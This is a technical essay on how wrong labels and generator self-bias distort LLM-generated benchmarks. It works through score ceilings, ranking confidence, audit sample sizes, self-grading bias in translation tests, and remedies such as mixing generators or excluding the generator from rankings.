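If 7.5% of items are faulty (e = 0.075) and all of them have wrong labels, a perfect model can score at most 92.5%, because it answers every sound item correctly and never matches a wrong label. This ceiling would be 96.5% at the low end of BenchMaker's interval for e and 84.6% at the high end. It is slightly higher if some faulty items have no correct option, because a perfect model has to guess on those and sometimes picks the stored answer.

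A model can score above the ceiling of 1 − e only by matching wrong labels. If the error rate e is 0.075 and a model scores 96%, the share of wrong labels it matches, m, must be at least (0.96 − 0.925) / 0.075, or about 47%. Such a score probably means that the error rate is lower than the builder thinks, that the model makes the same mistakes as the generator, or that it has memorized the answer key.

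The difference between the observed score and the accuracy on sound items is

S − a = −e(a − m)

Wrong labels lower a model's score if it answers sound items correctly more often than it matches wrong labels, as a strong model usually does. They can raise a weak model's score on a hard benchmark. For example, if 7.5% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers 10% of the sound items correctly and matches 40% of the wrong labels scores 12.25%.

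Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on MedCalc-Bench in early 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the new ones. The formula gives a similar loss. If 22% to 27% of the labels are wrong, a model with 85% accuracy that never matches a wrong label loses 19 to 23 points. The measured loss may be somewhat too large, because most of the new labels came from Gemini, and a model that made the same mistakes as Gemini would score too high against them.

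Training on a faulty answer key can make a model worse. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to match the original MedCalc-Bench labels and another to match the new ones. Both started with 28% accuracy on the 50 cases that physicians calculated. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%. The copy trained on the original labels had probably learned some of the answer key's mistakes, which would also raise its m on the original benchmark.

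The formula assumes that the grading is otherwise correct, but a correct reply can lose its point even when the label is right. In one cybersecurity benchmark, the software stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote its reasoning first, so its replies often ended before they reached an answer. Fixing this and allowing longer replies raised its score by 85.9 points. A builder should read some of the failed replies before blaming the labels for a low score.

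### Comparing two models

If two models have the same m, wrong labels don't change which one is expected to score higher, but they shrink the difference. If the models' accuracies on the sound items are a and b, the observed gap is (1 − e)(a − b), so a true gap of 4 points becomes 3.7 points when e is 0.075.

Yuan and colleagues use this to work out how confident a builder can be in a ranking. For observed scores A and B, with A the higher, they estimate the true gap as (A − B) / (1 − e). They then divide it by its standard error:

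z = (A − B)√N / √(A(1 − A) + B(1 − B))

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula because the gap and its standard error both contain the factor 1 / (1 − e), which cancels. The confidence that the first model is better is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Yuan and colleagues print 1 − Φ(z) instead, but that is the p-value, the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. With scores of 84% and 80% on 1,000 questions, z is 2.33, so Φ(z) is 99%, while the printed formula would give 1%.

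They conclude that a certain proportion of wrong labels doesn't affect the statistical significance of a ranking, as long as there is no bias. This is true once the scores are known, since the same two scores give the same z for any error rate. But wrong labels also change the scores. The table shows what to expect from two models with true accuracies of 90% and 86%, 1,000 questions and m = 0:

| Wrong labels | Expected scores | z | Confidence |
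|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% and 86.0% | 2.76 | 99.7% |
| 7.5% | 83.3% and 79.6% | 2.13 | 98.3% |
| 27% | 65.7% and 62.8% | 1.36 | 91.4% |

To get back to a z of 2.76, the benchmark would need about 1,700 questions with 7.5% wrong labels and about 4,100 with 27%.

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of the subject and that there are enough of them for the gap to follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the two models are equally likely to match a wrong label, which is doubtful when one of them wrote the questions.

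The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models normally answer the same questions. Strong models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the formula usually understates the confidence. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, the first model alone gets 60 right and the second alone gets 20 right. The gap is 4 points, as before, but calculating from these 80 questions alone gives a z of about 4.5 instead of 2.33. A mislabelled question that both models fail doesn't affect this comparison. Builders should publish results for each question so that others can compare models this way.

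BenchMaker's rankings agreed well with those from human-written benchmarks. Across 12 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.967 with MMLU-Pro scores and 0.935 with MATH scores. But the models ranged from phi-2, a small model from 2023, to the much stronger Qwen-Plus, and differences that large remain visible even when many labels are wrong. The correlations therefore provide little evidence of whether a generated benchmark can separate two leading models a point apart.

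### How many items to check

The size of an audit depends on what the builder wants to claim. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no faulty items among n random ones is (1 − e)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below e, the builder needs a sample large enough for this chance to be 5% or less. To estimate a rate p to within w on either side, the approximate sample size is

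n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| Claim | Items to check |
|---|---|
| Below 5%, if none are faulty | 59 |
| Below 2%, if none are faulty | 149 |
| Below 1%, if none are faulty | 299 |
| 7.5%, give or take 5 percentage points | 107 |
| 7.5%, give or take 2 points | 667 |
| 7.5%, give or take 1 point | 2,666 |

If the audit finds even one faulty item, the first requirement rises from 59 items to 93. An audit of 80 items, like BenchMaker's, is too small to show that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, even if it finds no errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter cut the error rate from 15% to 7.5%, a builder needs to check about 275 items from before the filter and 275 from after it.

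These numbers are right only if reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of faults, a measured rate of 7.5% means about 9.4% of the items are faulty.

Checking only flagged items finds more errors for the same effort, but it doesn't give the overall rate. For that, the builder also needs a random sample of the unflagged items:

e = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × error rate among unflagged)

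If the physicians' 50 cases are typical, the flagged items contribute about 22 percentage points to the share of wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench. If physicians also calculated the scores for 59 of the 761 unflagged items, chosen at random, and all of them matched their labels, the unflagged items could add at most about 4 points.

The sample sizes are also valid only if errors are independent. A faulty script can produce many wrong labels for the same medical score, and an error in one paper can affect every question based on it. A hundred items from five papers therefore give less information than a hundred items from a hundred papers, so auditors should sample from as many sources as possible.

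## When the model that writes the answers is also being measured

The generator is often one of the models that people want to rank. Suppose it recorded 4 as the correct answer to a question about the number needed to treat because it confuses relative and absolute risk reduction. When it takes the test, it will probably make the same mistake and be marked correct, while a better model that answers 34 will be marked wrong.

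### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much models gain from taking tests they generated themselves. Generated tests differ in difficulty, so a model's raw scores on two of them aren't comparable. The researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same questions. If R is this ratio, then

self-bias(M) = R(M on the benchmark that M generated) − R(M on a human-written benchmark)

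For example, a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, so R is 1.10. On a human-written benchmark, the model scores 70% and the reference models also average 70%, so R is 1.00. The self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models from 2024 and 2025 generated the tests using BenchMaker, an earlier system from the same lead author. The human-written benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these biases equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

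The measure is reliable only if the human-written score is fair, and it may not be. Some models did relatively worse on almost every generated benchmark than on the human-written one, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to contamination. A model that trained on MATH has an inflated R there, which makes its self-bias look too small. A contamination test flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, but that test also compares scores on human-written and generated questions, so it isn't independent evidence.

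R also depends on how difficult the questions are. A strong model that scores 90% when the others average 60% has an R of 1.5. On an easy test it might score 98% against an average of 90%, and R would be only 1.09. A strong model that writes easy questions can therefore seem to have no self-bias, or even negative self-bias.

### Wording, subject matter and labels

A generator may do well on its own test because it wrote the questions in a familiar style, chose subjects it knows, or stored its own mistakes as answers. Yuan and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time:

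| What came from the model being tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

For the second row, o3-mini rather than people reworded and labelled the questions, so its errors may affect the result.

The labels have by far the largest effect. The researchers calculate the labels' contribution as 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, but these are percentages of the sum of the first three rows. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the 0.103 for the whole benchmark, so the effects must overlap or depend on the questions used.

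A short proof in the paper shows why a model's own labels help it. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question. If model i labels the question and later answers it in a new session, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². If model j supplied the label, the probability is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Averaged over T models, the advantage of own labels over labels from a randomly chosen model is

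(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it doesn't involve the correct answer. In the clinical example, suppose one model answers 34 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, and another gives the same answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. On average, the models match their own labels 60% of the time and each other's 44% of the time.

The proof covers the average, but individual models can be exceptions. For example, a model that answers 34 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4 matches its own labels 52% of the time. It matches labels from a more consistent model, which gives the same answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 58% of the time.

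Since BenchMaker has no source text, all its labels come from what the generator knows and can work out. When the generator works from a paper, some wrong labels come from misreading the text, and it may not repeat those errors when it takes the test without the paper. Self-bias is therefore probably smaller for labels copied from a paper, but these experiments didn't include any.

### Writing the test and grading it

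Many tasks have no single correct answer, and the model that wrote the test may then grade it too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that they know less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, with 1 the best:

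| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on both of the others. The ranks in each column add up to much less than 6, so the models must often have tied.

Xu and colleagues define bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. The bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.55 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT. These figures compare each model's test with the other two, which may be biased themselves.

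To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations. The bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of texts that people had written. GPT's bias was −0.44, stronger than when it both wrote the test and graded it. These results support the researchers' conclusion that grading worsens the bias from writing, but the combined bias is not simply the sum of the two effects.

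The bias from writing the texts seems to come from repetition. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. The bias was about a third smaller in Gemini's and GPT's 50 most varied texts than in their 50 least varied, and it disappeared in Claude's 50 most varied.

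When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. Most research papers are in English, and a program can grade a short exact answer, so benchmarks like ArXivMath should avoid most of this bias. A generator that also grades proofs or long answers may still be biased towards itself. In a chatbot test with English prompts, GPT-4.1 had a bias of −0.21, while Gemini and Claude had almost none.

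### How shared errors reverse a ranking

Even when a program does the grading, wrong labels can put the weaker of two models first. Suppose that 75 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A strong model answers 92% of the sound items correctly and never matches a wrong label. The generator answers only 88% of the sound items correctly but matches 90% of its own wrong labels. The formula for the observed score gives:

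- **Strong model:** 0.925 × 0.92 + 0.075 × 0 = 85.1%
- **Generator:** 0.925 × 0.88 + 0.075 × 0.90 = 88.2%

The generator appears 3 points better than the other model, although it is actually 4 points worse. A larger benchmark only makes this wrong ranking look more certain. With 1,000 questions, the usual calculation gives about 98% confidence that the generator is the better model, and with 10,000 it leaves almost no doubt. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes the general point that a biased metric can misrank models systematically, while a noisy but unbiased one keeps them in the right order on average.

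For accuracies a and b on the sound items, with a the higher, and match rates m and m_G on the wrong labels, the generator overtakes the better model if

e(m_G − m) > (1 − e)(a − b)

The next table shows the largest true lead a generator can overturn if it matches 90% of its own wrong labels. The last column uses the 42% match rate from the earlier examples of shared errors.

| Wrong labels | Other model matches none | Other model matches 42% |
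|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 7.5% | 7.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 15% | 15.9 points | 8.5 points |

So shared errors between models make the benchmark fairer to the rival, although they also make the errors harder to detect.

Having the generator solve its own questions again may remove many errors without removing much of its advantage. Suppose 50 of the 75 wrong labels are slips, which the generator repeats 10% of the time, and 25 are firm mistakes, which it repeats 90% of the time. If we keep only the items where one new solution matches the label, about 5 slips and 22 or 23 firm mistakes remain. If the filter also keeps 90% of the sound items, the label error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.2%, but the share of total points that the generator gets from wrong labels falls only from 2.75% to 2.4%. The filter also drops sound items that the generator gets wrong, which further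 raises the generator's score.

### Models stronger than the generator

A generator has to solve a problem to produce a derived label, and it may get the answer wrong even with access to the paper. A stronger model that solves the problem is then marked wrong. An agreement filter may catch the error, but only by removing a hard question from the benchmark.

A model's score can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a new version answers 98% of the sound items correctly instead of 96%, and matches 10% of the wrong labels instead of 42%. If 7.5% of the labels are wrong, its score drops from 92.0% to 91.4%, because it loses more points by repeating fewer of the generator's mistakes than it gains on the sound items.

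An answer copied from a paper can avoid this because the paper's authors did the difficult part. For the RealMath question about Peisert graphs, the generator only had to find the formula in the paper, while a solver has to derive it. The stored answer can therefore be right even if the generator couldn't have derived it.

ArXivMath suggests that this works in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview writes the questions but, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, scored only 66.4% on them, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.5. With 103 questions, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, making it weak evidence about which model is better. But people reviewed the questions, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of Gemini's failures, and it can evidently write questions that it can't answer.

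An answer copied from a paper is a reliable label only if it is correct and the question keeps all its conditions and has only one answer. RealMath's permutation question lost the word "shallow", so a strong model would be marked wrong even though the answer was copied from the paper.

### Agreement with human-written benchmarks

Despite these problems, generated benchmarks often rank models in much the same order as human-written ones do. BenchMaker's scores correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.967, and *YourBench* reports that its rebuilt sections of MMLU preserved the ranking of the models tested.

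Majurski and Matuszek compared generated questions with human-written ones from 12 datasets. For multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators, the correlation between the model rankings on the two sets was 0.91, and the correlation between accuracies was 0.74. For open answers, the rank correlation was only 0.61. Results varied greatly by generator. For multiple choice, the rank correlation was 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick's questions and 0.25 for those from the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%.

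Llama 4 Maverick had also reworded the human-written questions and written the incorrect answer options for them, which might have made them more like the questions it generated. But the results barely changed when other models did the rewording.

In a separate test, Majurski and Matuszek rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks. Between the rebuilt and original versions, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 and their rank 0.83. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of the generated items by hand and found 111 fully accurate, so 7.5% were faulty, the same rate as in the hand check of BenchMaker. A benchmark with a fairly high correlation can therefore still have enough wrong labels to reverse a close ranking.

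*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of generators. Six models wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts, and ten models answered them. After filtering, 14,893 questions remained. The models' ranking on these questions matched a reference ranking much more closely in some subjects than in others. Some of the reference rankings came from the generated questions, so matching them doesn't necessarily mean matching the ranking from a human-written test.

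Models' skill at answering questions correlated at only 0.37 with their skill at writing them, so the model at the top of a leaderboard isn't necessarily the best at writing questions. Two people also reviewed 146 questions, and at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five of them.

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-bias by comparing each model family's scores on its own questions with its scores on other families' questions. In English computer science, where they added Claude and Grok, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower. The researchers point out that a family may write harder questions, so Claude's lower score doesn't show that it is biased against itself. All the models together averaged 85.7% on Claude's questions and about 88.7% on the others, so difficulty explains roughly 3 of the 9 points. Qwen scored 3.1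 points lower on its own questions, but these were about 4 points harder for all the models together, so Qwen did slightly better on them relative to the other models.

The advantages are smaller than in the Silencer experiments, perhaps because Zheng and colleagues removed many questions whose labels a judge model considered wrong.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation across models of very different strength depends mostly on the large differences. Suppose that six models take a human-written test and a generated one:

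| Model | Human-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 60% |
| D | 75% | 75% |
| E | 88% | 92% |
| F | 92% | 88% |

The generated test ranks the wrong model first, even though the correlation between the scores is 0.995. This hardly matters for telling a weak model from a strong one, but someone using the test to choose between E and F would pick the wrong one.

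The correlation can also change with the set-up. In the original BenchMaker tests, it was 0.967 for MMLU-Pro and 0.935 for MATH. When Yuan and colleagues used BenchMaker as the starting point for Silencer, the average correlations were 0.68 and 0.79. They used different generators, wrote 50 questions per subject instead of 500, and tested no model as weak as phi-2. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation.

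A more useful check takes all pairs of models that score within, say, 5 points of each other on a human-written test and counts how often the generated test ranks them in the same order. Builders should separately report the pairs that include the generator, because self-bias affects those most.

### Papers written with AI help

A copied label is independent of the models being tested only if people worked out the result. Results worked out by people alone are becoming less common in mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and found that the share disclosing AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for Epoch AI, found a similar rise, from 4% in April to 25% in August.

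If a model helped to prove a theorem, a question about that theorem may be unusually easy for a related model. If the proof contains one of the model's typical mistakes, the generator may copy the false result as the gold label, and related models may then give the same false answer and be marked correct. The benefit would probably go to only a few companies, since Jin and colleagues found that 60% of the papers disclosing AI use named an OpenAI model and 22% named one from Anthropic.

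ArXivMath avoids papers that mention AI help, but this rule excludes a growing share of new papers. At August's rate, it would exclude about a quarter of them. The effect is uneven across subjects. From March to August, 20% of papers in combinatorics disclosed AI use, compared with 5.5% in the analysis of partial differential equations.

Jin and colleagues classified just over half of the disclosing papers as using AI only for tasks such as editing, programming or finding references. A builder could keep those and exclude only papers where AI contributed to the mathematics, which were 14% of papers in August. Alternatively, the builder could keep all the papers, record which models the authors used, and check whether a model's rank changes without the questions from papers that used it.

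### Mixing several generators

Silencer tries to reduce self-bias by using several generators, which pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and answer them all. Each generator reconsiders its labels after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the questions into a single test reduced it to 0.022, and weighting the generators unequally reduced it to 0.014. Across six combinations of task and method, the full system reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

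Most of the reduction probably comes from dilution, since if five generators contribute equally, each writes only a fifth of the test. Most of the wrong labels remain after the generators reconsider them. o3-mini, used in place of human judges, rated 87.7% of the labels correct before this step and 89.2% afterward. A model that wrote none of the questions is also still at a small disadvantage to those that wrote some.

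Generators get more weight when their questions rank the models much as the whole mixture does. This works if each generator has a different bias. If most of them share a bias, the system gives less weight to the generator that doesn't have it.

With the weights, increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced self-bias from 0.030 to 0.005. In an unweighted mixture, self-bias stayed at 0.021 when the researchers increased the number of questions per subject from 50 to 200. The full system uses about 30% more tokens, which is worthwhile if the benchmark is used to rank its own generators.

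A mixture can do worse than its best member. For open answers, Majurski and Matuszek found a rank correlation of 0.85 for questions from Gemma 3 27B alone, compared with 0.61 for their mixture. But they needed human-written questions to find this out, and someone building a benchmark in a new field may not have any.

### Leaving the generator out

The simplest solution is to leave the generator out of any ranking based on its own questions. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order, with Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. The gaps between the open models were large, and none of those models had written the test.

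If several models generate questions, the builder can compare each pair using only questions that neither of them wrote. In the translation experiment, GPT beats Claude on Gemini's test (1.525 against 1.564), Gemini beats Claude on GPT's test, and Gemini beats GPT on Claude's. Each model ranks first on its own test, but these comparisons still give a consistent order, with Gemini first, GPT second and Claude third. Two of the gaps are only about 0.04 and 0.05, so the order could easily be due to chance.

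Leaving out only the generator may not be enough, because models from the same company tend to share errors. Leaving out the whole family is safer, although an unrelated model that makes the same mistakes still has an advantage.

### Expert checks and hand-written questions

If the generator has to be in the ranking, experts can check only the items on which exactly one of the two models earned the point, because the others don't affect the gap. In the example of the reversed ranking, suppose that the strong model alone gets 60 of the 925 sound items right, and the generator alone gets 23. The generator also matches about 68 wrong labels, so it leads 91 to 60. If experts check these 151 items and remove the 68 with wrong labels, the strong model leads 60 to 23.

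The experts have to check the items that favour either model, without knowing which model gave which answer. Checking only the generator's successes would remove faulty items that favour the generator but leave those that favour the other model. The result also applies only to these two models, so a builder who wants to rank many should have experts check a random subset and score all the models on it. Distinguishing a score of 92% from one of 88% with 95% confidence takes about 430 sound items.

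People can also write the questions themselves. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, wrote 200 questions about electrical power systems by hand, partly to avoid biases from a model's assumptions and ways of reasoning. Two of the researchers prepared the reference answers independently and compared them, and they used programs to compute the numerical ones. This removes the direct link between the answer key and any of the ten models they tested. The key may still contain human mistakes, but there is no special reason to expect a model to repeat them.

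The disadvantage is that there are only 200 questions. That is enough to establish the gap between GPT-5.4 (73.5%) and GPT-5.1 (61.0%), but a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. Each of the five categories has only 40 questions, so a category score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

A small hand-written set can still help measure the generator's self-bias. The builder can give it and the large generated set to the same models, then apply Silencer's formula. If the generator scores 70% on 200 hand-written questions and the reference models average 65%, the standard error of R is about 0.05. The builder could then detect a self-bias somewhat above 0.10, but would probably miss a smaller one, such as the average of 0.058 in language understanding.
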